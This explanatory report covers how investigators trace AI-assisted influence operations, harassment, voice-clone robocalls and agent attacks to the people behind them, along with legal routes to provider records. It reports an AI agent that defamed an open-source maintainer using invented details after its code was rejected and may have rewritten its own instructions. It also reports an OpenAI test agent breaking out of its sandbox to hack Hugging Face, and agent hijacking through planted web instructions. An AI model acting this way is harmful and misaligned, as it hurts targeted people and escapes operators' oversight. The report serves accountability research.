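OpenAI's investigators often start with suspicious accounts and then search the internet for what those accounts produced. In the February 2026 report, they describe a group of ChatGPT accounts with ties to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user typed in Russian and asked for batches of short comments in English.

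One prompt produced seven posts for X, and the investigators found six of them there, each under a different account. They also matched four posts from another batch to four Telegram channels. Two of these channels had quoted the other two, so they seemed to be reacting to one another. None of the accounts that posted the comments declared a connection with Rybar.

Six strangers could hardly have separately written six of the seven texts in one batch, so the match shows that the posts had a common source. An outside researcher could not have shown this so clearly by comparing the wording. The match does not show that Rybar ran the six accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to X, and the accounts also published material that its models had not written. The accounts may have belonged to Rybar, to paying customers, or to volunteers in a private chat group where somebody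 hands out ready-made posts. A commercial arrangement is plausible because the same ChatGPT user had asked for help translating a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients.

The batch also allowed a rough comparison of reach, because all the posts came from one model at one moment. The most-viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

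### Status reports on harassing dissidents

Another account in the same report contained a more unusual record, a document written by the operator. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI associates with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

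The user had also asked for edits to other status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The investigators then looked for public traces of what the user described.

| What the user wrote | What investigators found in public |
|---|---|
| The Takaichi campaign had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" | The hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October 2025, on accounts whose creation dates clustered around then |
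| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" exposed personal details of more than 20 dissidents | That name in the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had connected in 2024 to a known Chinese operation, Spamouflage |
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 news report of the same hoax, and an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" |
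| Operators opened Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents | Five imitations of the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements had broken the law | Nothing |
| Operators forged papers from a US county court and sent them to a social media platform to get content removed | Nothing |

The hashtag is the strongest of these matches. Someone who invented the reports could have learned about the obituary hoax and the website from public reporting, but hardly anyone had seen the hashtag. The Pixiv memes had at most 108 views and the YouTube videos four, so anyone who knew the phrase in October had probably helped to spread it or heard about it from someone who had. An X account that used the hashtag in November gave further support. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January insulting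 a dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the user had described attacks on both.

The user's account is the only evidence for the impersonated officials and the forged court papers. The user was quoting a security official about the court papers, and the official added that nobody had completed the attempt. OpenAI also could not confirm that operators had sent the false complaints meant to get Hui's X account restricted, although the account was restricted in late November.

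The user's figures need the same care. According to one status report, 300 operators worked on influence operations in a single province. That number may be too high, because officials have reason to exaggerate their activity to their superiors. Another report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. These poor results are easier to believe because the writer had nothing to gain by inventing them.

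CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that all this comes from one account. OpenAI did not publish the evidence tying its user to law enforcement, which is what outsiders most need to check. Output matching would have found nothing, because the public posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user mentioned tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run privately.

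### The New Hampshire robocall

Phone records and a payment exposed the best-known AI impersonation in American politics. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a well-known local Democrat.

Each phone company knows which company handed it a call, so a trade body called the Industry Traceback Group traced the calls back from the voters' phones, one company at a time. The trace led to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the network, and to its customer, a Texas firm called Life Corporation. New Hampshire's attorney general named both on 6 February, about two weeks after the calls.

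That identified the sender's equipment but not who ordered the calls. Later that month Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, and showed the reporters messages and payment records. Kramer then admitted he was behind the calls. Fortune (2024) reports that Kramer had done some work for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, but that he said he had acted alone.

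Provider records would have led to Carpenter, who made the recording, rather than to Kramer. The security firm Pindrop had concluded from the audio that the voice probably came from ElevenLabs, a voice cloning company, and Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. Carpenter said he had not known what Kramer would do with the recording. An investigator with only the account would have had to ask Carpenter who paid him.

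The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he had broken the Truth in Caller ID Act. The penalty was therefore for the false number, and the FCC could have imposed it even if a person had mimicked Biden's voice. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024).

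New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison, and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count, although he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not approved, and that Biden, whom the message never named, was not a declared candidate in it. Nobody at the trial disputed that Kramer was responsible, so the case shows that prosecutors can identify the right person and still lack a law that fits what he did.

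### Warrants for prompts

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when police can get data from companies that carry or store messages. OpenAI follows the Act's distinction between content and non-content data. It discloses non-content data in response to a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, but requires a search warrant for prompts and outputs (OpenAI, 2025).

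It is not obvious that a 1986 law about messages covers conversations with an AI model. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does, because courts have for over 20 years treated the data that passes between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications. The government seems to agree, since it cited the act in the Maine warrant, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. A warrant requirement based only on a company's own rules is less secure. xAI's policy, for instance, lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants but does not specify that prompts require a warrant.

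Whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat histories is also unsettled. The Supreme Court has long held that people lose their expectation of privacy in facts they voluntarily give to a company such as a bank. It narrowed that rule in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. Chat histories are at least as revealing as location, which suggests a similar result, but as of May the Congressional Research Service had found no federal court decision on the question.

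*Chatrie* also involved a "geofence" warrant, which asks for everyone who was near a place at a certain time. The justices left the validity of that warrant to the lower courts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A demand for every user who asked a chatbot about some subject raises the same problem, and Best Lawyers distinguishes it from a demand for one suspect's chats. A search for the author of a distinctive threat falls between these two. The police don't know the suspect's name, but the text may be unusual enough to match only one account. The more ordinary the text, the more innocent people the search exposes. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a search for everyone who looked up a street address, which could catch an arsonist along with party guests and a pizza courier.

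Requests to OpenAI are growing fast, though from a low level.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The latest row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 146 of the 224 non-content cases and 62 of the 75 content cases.

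### Emergencies and private lawsuits

A provider can also disclose data without a court order when it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI asks the officer to explain the emergency, why there is no time for normal legal process, and how the data would avert the harm. It granted one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. A kidnapping call would probably qualify, but a campaign to ruin someone's reputation would not.

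Impersonators can exploit this route too. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who sent forged emergency requests, some from hacked police email accounts. A stalker who can pass for a detective could get a target's address the same way. Providers, including OpenAI, now commonly make officers apply through a portal that checks their identity, but the pressure to answer quickly remains.

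A victim whom the police won't help can sue, and a lawyer can then send the provider a civil subpoena. OpenAI (2026) accepts these subpoenas and, where the law allows, notifies the user before disclosing anything. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as forbidding companies to give private litigants the contents of messages. If Pfefferkorn is right that the act covers chatbots, a victim may get the name on an account from the provider but would have to seek the prompts from the harasser.

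### Europe's new orders

Getting records takes longer for police outside the provider's country. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, and under its policy at the start of 2026, police from anywhere but Ireland had to go through government-to-government channels. Such requests take ten months on average, according to the European Commission, and the provider may have deleted the data by then.

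The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, is meant to speed up cross-border requests for records. An authority in one member state can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a full request.

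The records investigators can get depend on the crime. In any criminal case, a prosecutor can ask for sign-up details, or for network addresses needed only to identify a user. Obtaining prompts and outputs requires a judge's approval and, except for certain listed offences, a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. In Germany, a private threat to kill someone carries a maximum of two years. German police investigating such a threat could therefore learn who held an account but not read the user's prompts, unless they were also investigating a more serious crime, such as stalking.

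The regulation may also not cover every AI company. It covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of what they offer. A chatbot that keeps years of conversations probably meets that test, but a website that clones a voice, returns the file and keeps nothing may not.

### When the provider goes to the police

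Providers sometimes contact the police without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and trained reviewers read them in context. The company bans users who break its rules on violence, and notifies police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others. A harasser who uses ChatGPT to write insults may lose the account, but the victim and the police will probably never hear of it.

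The threshold became a public dispute after 10 February 2026, when 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025, and the company had banned it after human review but had not told the police. In late February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. She also said the company would report the account if it found it now.

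O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after police published her name. Linking accounts to one person is difficult even for a company that holds all the records.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026). *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the suit, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. *AI GOVERNANCE* (CIVICUS Lens, 2026) reports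 that OpenAI faced 38 such suits in one US federal court by late November.

It is unknown whether AI providers have a legal duty to warn, since no court has ever applied one to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The nearest precedent is a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court that therapists must protect people their patients threaten. A therapist knows the patient, but a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from someone who may be angry, writing a novel or planning a murder. OpenAI has argued in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

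Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its protocols, The Logic reported. Experts interviewed for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution, because forced reporting would increase surveillance by companies and governments. The size of ChatGPT's user base also supports caution, because even an accurate filter could flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose that 800 of its roughly 800 million weekly users are planning violence, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would produce 720 correct alarms and about 80,000 false ones. The number of planners and the filter's accuracy are invented, but the example shows why a human has to read the conversations before anyone calls the police, and why a company afraid of lawsuits might start to report doubtful cases.

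OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the number compares with earlier quarters. One case OpenAI cited involves a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his questions, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal if, for example, the chatbot had been playing a character in a story.

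### Should providers check who their customers are?

A provider's records are less useful for identifying someone when anyone can open an account with a throwaway email address. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some people want AI companies to do the same. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for a government ID before they could use certain models. ID checks would deter people who act on impulse, such as an angry colleague who wants to clone a voice, but would do less to stop organised fraudsters, who can buy a stolen identity or forge a document with an image generator.

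The privacy objection is that a user's name would be attached to their chat history. The digital rights group EFF compares a chat history to a handwritten diary and expects people to stop seeking help from chatbots if they fear exposure. Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

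Another objection is that people have good reasons to speak anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. That ruling protects the leaflet's author, but it doesn't follow that an AI company must accept anonymous customers. Anonymity is still a practical concern because people increasingly write with AI tools. A dissident who used a chatbot to translate an article would leave their real name with a company that governments can subpoena.

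Governments have misused their powers to demand user records. The US Department of Homeland Security sent Reddit 21 administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, in the second half of 2025. According to EFF, immigration authorities have had to withdraw some of the department's subpoenas after users went to court or companies resisted. EFF argues that those subpoenas broke the law and violated free speech rights. Users can resist a demand only if they know about it. OpenAI's policy is to notify users before disclosing their records unless the law forbids it, though this also alerts guilty users.

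These objections are strong against identity checks for all chatbot users, but much weaker against checks for services that clone real people's voices. Customers of those services are asking for a way to pass as somebody else, which few whistleblowers or dissidents need. Requiring checks only for voice cloning would have put Carpenter's name on file but not Kramer's, and Carpenter used his own name anyway when NBC called.

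### Where the records run out

Open-weight models most limit what investigators can get from companies. When an operator runs one on their own computer, no company has the prompts to hand over, even under a warrant. The status reports from China suggest that operators already do some of their work this way, and better records at OpenAI or Google would encourage others to do the same. Writing a threat takes little skill, so a small model like those in Olejnik's experiment would be enough. To get the prompts, an investigator must seize the operator's computer, which requires first identifying a suspect by other methods.

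Operators also spread their work across companies. A user who was probably Russian wrote propaganda about Africa with ChatGPT and also asked it to alter a picture that seemed to come from Google's Gemini. Some of the user's content appeared on Facebook pages that Meta later removed. No one company could see the whole operation, and OpenAI began looking into the user only because of a lead from Meta.

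When someone signs in with a stolen password, the platform records everything they generate under the account owner's name. Login records can expose the theft if they show a new device or country just before the threat, and so can a sudden change in the language or subject of the prompts. The login records will not help much if the thief lives with the owner and uses the same laptop.

Delay can leave a victim without evidence because providers delete records. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, and a police preservation request saves only what still exists when it arrives. In the Pikesville case, police made an arrest about three months after the fake recording appeared. If the maker had used a service with a 30-day limit and deleted the file at once, police would have had to identify the service and send a preservation request within the first month. A provider can also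 choose to keep less data. Pfefferkorn recalls that warrants for location data grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply.

Even when records survive, the provider alone decides what most people see of them. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), although the company had shared the second account with police. OpenAI is a defendant in that case and also holds the main evidence. It also chooses which cases and excerpts to publish in its reports on influence operations, and it has a commercial interest in examples where its model refused to help.

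A court can compel the release of more records than a newspaper or a researcher can. But a person accused because of an account's prompts also needs the replies, and the login records for the weeks before, in case somebody else was using the account. If the provider has deleted these records, the accused may have no other way to show that somebody else was using it.

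## Tracing an AI agent to the person who runs it

Account records usually lead to someone who typed a prompt and used the result. AI agents make attribution harder because the account's owner may never have asked for the harmful act. An agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out steps, such as searching the web, running programs and posting messages, without a person approving each one. Its operator may learn about an attack only after it appears online, or may falsely claim not to have known.

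### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, proposed a change to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands the new code, and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from.

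The account belonged to an agent using the name MJ Rathbun. It replied with a link to its own blog, where it had attacked Shambaugh by name in a post of about 1,100 words. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the post drew on his past contributions and personal information from the web, presented invented details as fact, and accused him of insecurity and prejudice. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

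The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility, but the public did not know who was running MJ Rathbun.

The account had been easy to recognise as an agent. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed to the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, a running joke among users of OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. Shambaugh wrote at first that nobody could find out whose computer the agent was running on. That was true for a volunteer without legal powers, but GitHub should have had login records, and any company that supplied the agent's model probably had an account and a payment card on file.

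The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had run it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from their own files) with its own accounts. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they also rotated between several AI models from different companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did.

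The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work. They said that when it reported comments from other people, they usually told it to respond without asking first. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. However, one sentence of the statement Shambaugh published reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the surrounding sentences are denials, but the operator's word is the only evidence for that reading.

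Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. He later noted that the operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is similar evidence of control but does not reveal a name. He found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt, so the operator remains publicly anonymous.

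### Five explanations and the records that separate them

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand. The 75% covers both an agent whose operator gave it a combative personality and one that developed such a personality by editing its own instructions. He did not consider a hijacking, but an investigator should, because an agent reads text written by strangers, and instructions hidden in a web page can redirect it.

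| Explanation | Records that would support it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | A message before the post that names the target or approves a draft | The operator; the model's provider |
| The operator gave loose instructions | Standing instructions in the operator's hand that encourage aggression but name no target | The operator; the model's provider |
| Somebody else hijacked the agent | A login from an unfamiliar address, use of a stolen key, or planted instructions in something the agent read | The platform; the provider; the owner of the web page |
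| A human posed as an agent | No model use when the posts appeared, and no bills for it | The provider; the card company |
| The agent did it unprompted | Complete logs with no hostile instruction from anyone, and earlier versions of the instructions that show the agent's own edits | The operator; the provider, in part |

Missing records are weak evidence for the fourth explanation, because an agent running on a downloaded open-weight model would also leave no provider records or bills.

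The most useful document in the Rathbun case is SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The version the operator released describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the heading "Don't stand down". Grammar and spelling mistakes in some lines suggest that a person typed those lines. But the agent could also edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when certain lines, including "Don't stand down", had appeared or changed.

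A dated history of the file would help show whether the operator or the agent added those lines, but the operator controls the file and could have rewritten it before releasing it. A provider's copy would be more reliable. The agent reads its files at the start of each session, so the text of SOUL.md should have gone to whichever company hosted the model that day, along with the operator's short messages. If that company still has its logs, they contain the file as it was when the agent wrote the attack.

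The public evidence is less decisive. Shambaugh charted the account's GitHub activity using a method a reader suggested, and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. No one person could have typed all that by hand. But *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, rates round-the-clock activity as a low-value clue because it is easy to mimic. Such activity also doesn't distinguish an agent acting alone from one whose operator sent it a single hostile message in the seventh hour.

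Writing style also doesn't show whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and the usual marks of AI prose. Two different writers probably produced them, but that would be true even if the operator had ordered the attack.

Bollinger and colleagues seem to describe this incident as a case of an agent publishing "autonomously", which is a firmer claim than Shambaugh's own conclusion. His odds are one person's judgement, and he was the target. They seem reasonable, but they still leave a one-in-four chance that a human meant to do it.

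Agents sometimes cause harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong with its test. As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*, Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic whom to contact, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The operator was a large company already looking into its own logs.

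### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the account behind an agent whose operator stays silent. It relies on the fact that an agent sends much of what it reads to its model:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a reply to a scam message.
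2. The authority notes the time at which the agent read it.
3. It asks each provider to search the model inputs from a few minutes either side of that time.
4. A provider that finds the signal can identify the account, and then warn or suspend the user or answer a warrant.

Any long passage that is unique within the time window can serve as the signal. In principle, Shambaugh's own comment rejecting the code would have worked, since the agent replied to it. But the comment was public, and other people's agents may have read it at about the same time, so a message that only one agent will see is a better test.

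Codes work when the operator isn't trying to hide. In the experiments, the search recovered every code the researchers put into a conversation. An operator who expects a code can destroy it by having a program reword everything before the model sees it. Against this, the researchers use several ordinary traits together, such as the writer's mood and habits of phrasing, which tend to survive rewording. The provider reports a match when it finds enough of these traits in one session.

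When each conversation was marked with five traits and three were enough for a match, the method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 conversations were under way in the time window, that would produce about 150 false matches for one true match. Requiring six traits out of nine cut the false matches to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The method therefore produces a list of accounts to examine, which Chocron and colleagues want the provider to review before anyone acts. Deliberate evasion works fairly well in short exchanges. When the evading program knew the full list of possible traits and rewrote any it found, the success rate in the five-trait conversations fell to 19%.

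The conversations were synthetic and covered everyday requests for help, so the rates for real harassment could differ. The method also can't trace an agent that runs entirely on the operator's own machine.

### Identifiers for agents

Other proposals would give each agent an identity from the start, so that nobody has to search for its owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "traceable identity", in which each agent has a unique identifier and credentials that expire, permit only certain actions and cannot be transferred to another agent. Websites could then check what they were dealing with, investigators could trace an act afterwards, and somebody could step in when an agent malfunctioned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each running copy should have its own identifier, because copies of the same agent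 may act differently, and recommends logging every action and every handover between agents.

The proposals differ on who would learn the operator's name. Many commercial systems register each agent to a named person or company and let the business that runs the system watch what the agent does. China has built a national system that hides the name from websites. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by people from the organisations behind the system, describes how it divides the records between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center knows which agents belong to which pseudonym but not who is behind the pseudonym. A legal authority that wants the name has to compel both to disclose their records. The system was due to launch in the third quarter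 of 2026.

This would protect a shopkeeper from a prying platform, but it would do very little for a Chinese dissident. He and colleagues concede that the barrier is organisational and not mathematical, and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone.

A third approach makes ownership a legal requirement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. The law would recognize the company's actions only if they carried a digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to need such companies in order to hold money and pay for computing. That may be true of agents that trade or sign contracts, but an agent that writes insults needs only a free blog and a cheap computer, so its operator would have no reason to form a company for it.

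The main weakness of all these schemes is that people can run agents privately. An identifier helps only where websites turn away agents that lack one, and the Chinese system leaves that choice to each service. An agent can also work through an ordinary browser and an account that a person opened. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent leaves the same traces as a human user of that machine. A website that wanted to exclude unidentified agents would therefore have to make its human visitors prove something about themselves too, which would deprive whistleblowers and harassment victims of their anonymity.

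Identifiers can also point to the wrong person. Somebody can register an agent in the name of a paid or deceived stand-in, whom He and colleagues call a straw principal. If a stranger hijacks a registered agent, the identifier still correctly names the operator, whose only fault was leaving the agent exposed. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. He and colleagues wrote before the Chinese system's launch, so they describe its design but report no results from its use.

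### "The AI did it"

People who exploit the liar's dividend claim that real evidence is fake. An agent's operator can instead admit that the evidence is real and the agent is theirs, but deny having chosen the act. This is plausible because agents do misbehave, and it is hard to check because the operator often holds the only complete logs. An operator who did order an attack could delete the message ordering it and release the rest of the logs.

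In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduced, MJ Rathbun defended its operator by arguing that an operator, unlike an employee's boss, can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. This is a poor argument, because an operator can switch the agent off. MJ Rathbun's operator left it running for six days after the attack and, by their own account, suggested that it act more professionally. Those six days count against the operator whichever of the explanations is right, unless somebody else had control.

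Courts have been unreceptive to the defence that an AI acted on its own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was to blame.

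According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. The European Commission also dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Victims therefore have to rely on ordinary law, which holds humans responsible. GitHub's terms similarly allow a person to set up an account for a program but make that person responsible for what it does.

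Under ordinary law, the five explanations lead to different results. An operator who ordered a defamatory post is in much the same position as one who wrote it, and so is a human who posed as an agent. If the operator gave loose instructions, the question is usually whether they were careless. A private person who sues for defamation in the United States must show at least negligence, and telling an agent to answer critics without checking with anyone looks negligent, though courts have barely begun to consider such facts. An operator whose agent was hijacked may have no liability unless their security was poor. If the agent acted unprompted, the outcome would probably depend on whether the operator should have expected such behavior, which becomes harder to deny as more cases like Shambaugh's come to light.

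Criminal law is less helpful to victims than civil law, because harassment and blackmail offences generally require the accused to have intended the conduct or at least known about it. An operator who did not know what the agent was doing may have committed no crime, so prosecutors need the messages and logs more than a civil claimant does.

A victim has to find the operator before any of these rules matter. In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub to hand over the account's records. Courts usually want evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Much of what the agent wrote, such as the accusation of insecurity, is opinion, which is not defamatory. The invented details would have been a better basis for a claim, if they damaged his reputation enough to justify the cost of suing.

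## Testing for a false flag and weighing the evidence

By this stage investigators may hold a genuine message, several linked accounts and some company records that all seem to point to the same group. Before accusing that group, they have to consider whether someone else arranged the evidence. Analysts often skip this step. They pick the most likely culprit by intuition and find that the evidence fits, although much of it would fit other culprits equally well.

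### Comparing the suspects

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, devised a procedure to counter this habit and set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The US National Academies describe it as perhaps the best known of the structured methods that intelligence analysts use. Applied to a threat, its eight steps are:

1. List every plausible culprit, with help from people who think differently. The list should include the group that the message names, an impostor, and someone close to the victim.
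2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to exist if a particular suspect were guilty but is missing.
3. Take one clue at a time and ask how probable it would be if each suspect in turn were responsible.
4. Set aside clues that are about equally probable whoever did it.
5. Try to rule suspects out. The likeliest culprit is usually the one with the least evidence against them, which may not be the one with the most evidence for them.
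6. Find the few clues on which the conclusion depends, and work out what would follow if each were mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely every remaining suspect is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Write down in advance which discoveries would change the conclusion.

The third step differs most from what people naturally do. Heuer compares a weak clue to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. In an invented example with invented numbers, a city councillor receives an emailed threat in the name and style of G, a political group.

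| Clue that investigators might find | If G sent it | If a stranger imitated G | If a former member imitated G | If someone close to the councillor imitated G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G's name, slogans and style | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| A denial from G | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| A reference to a private family argument | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Payment for the email account with G's bank card | Quite likely | Very unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely |

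Only the last two clues help distinguish between the suspects, so investigators should look for those before the first two, which newspapers would report. Heuer also suggests noting how easily someone could have faked each clue and who had a reason to.

Investigators should not rule out an impostor just because they have seen no sign of one. Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation, which lacks evidence in its favour, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. A competent deception leaves few signs, so it usually starts out unproven. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, shortly before India did so. India had good reason to hide its preparations, so the absence of signs meant little.

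The procedure has performed less well in tests than its reputation suggests. Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on the same problem. Those who used it skipped some of the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. The list of suspects and the clue-by-clue question still seem worth keeping, because they take little effort and listing suspects makes an investigator less likely to overlook the culprit.

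### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far one strong clue outweighs several weak ones, which a table of words doesn't. The investigator multiplies the odds by a clue's likelihood ratio, as with a detector's alarm.

In the councillor's case, suppose that before anyone examines the email, there is a 60% chance that G is the culprit and a 40% chance that some impostor is. The odds on G are then 1.5 to 1. When imitation was hard, G's style would have appeared in 80% of the threats that G sent and 4% of those that an impostor sent in its name. The ratio is 20, so finding G's style in the email would have raised the odds to 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

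If a text generator lets 60% of impostors reproduce the style, the ratio drops to 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33, and the odds drop to 2 to 1. Such tools may also increase the number of impostors, so that G is less likely than an impostor to be the culprit even before the style is considered.

| Situation | G's probability before the clue | Clue's probability if G did it | Clue's probability if an impostor did it | Ratio | G's probability after the clue |
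|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation is hard | 60% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 20 | 97% |
| Imitation is cheap | 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 67% |
| Imitation is cheap and impostors are common | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 47% |
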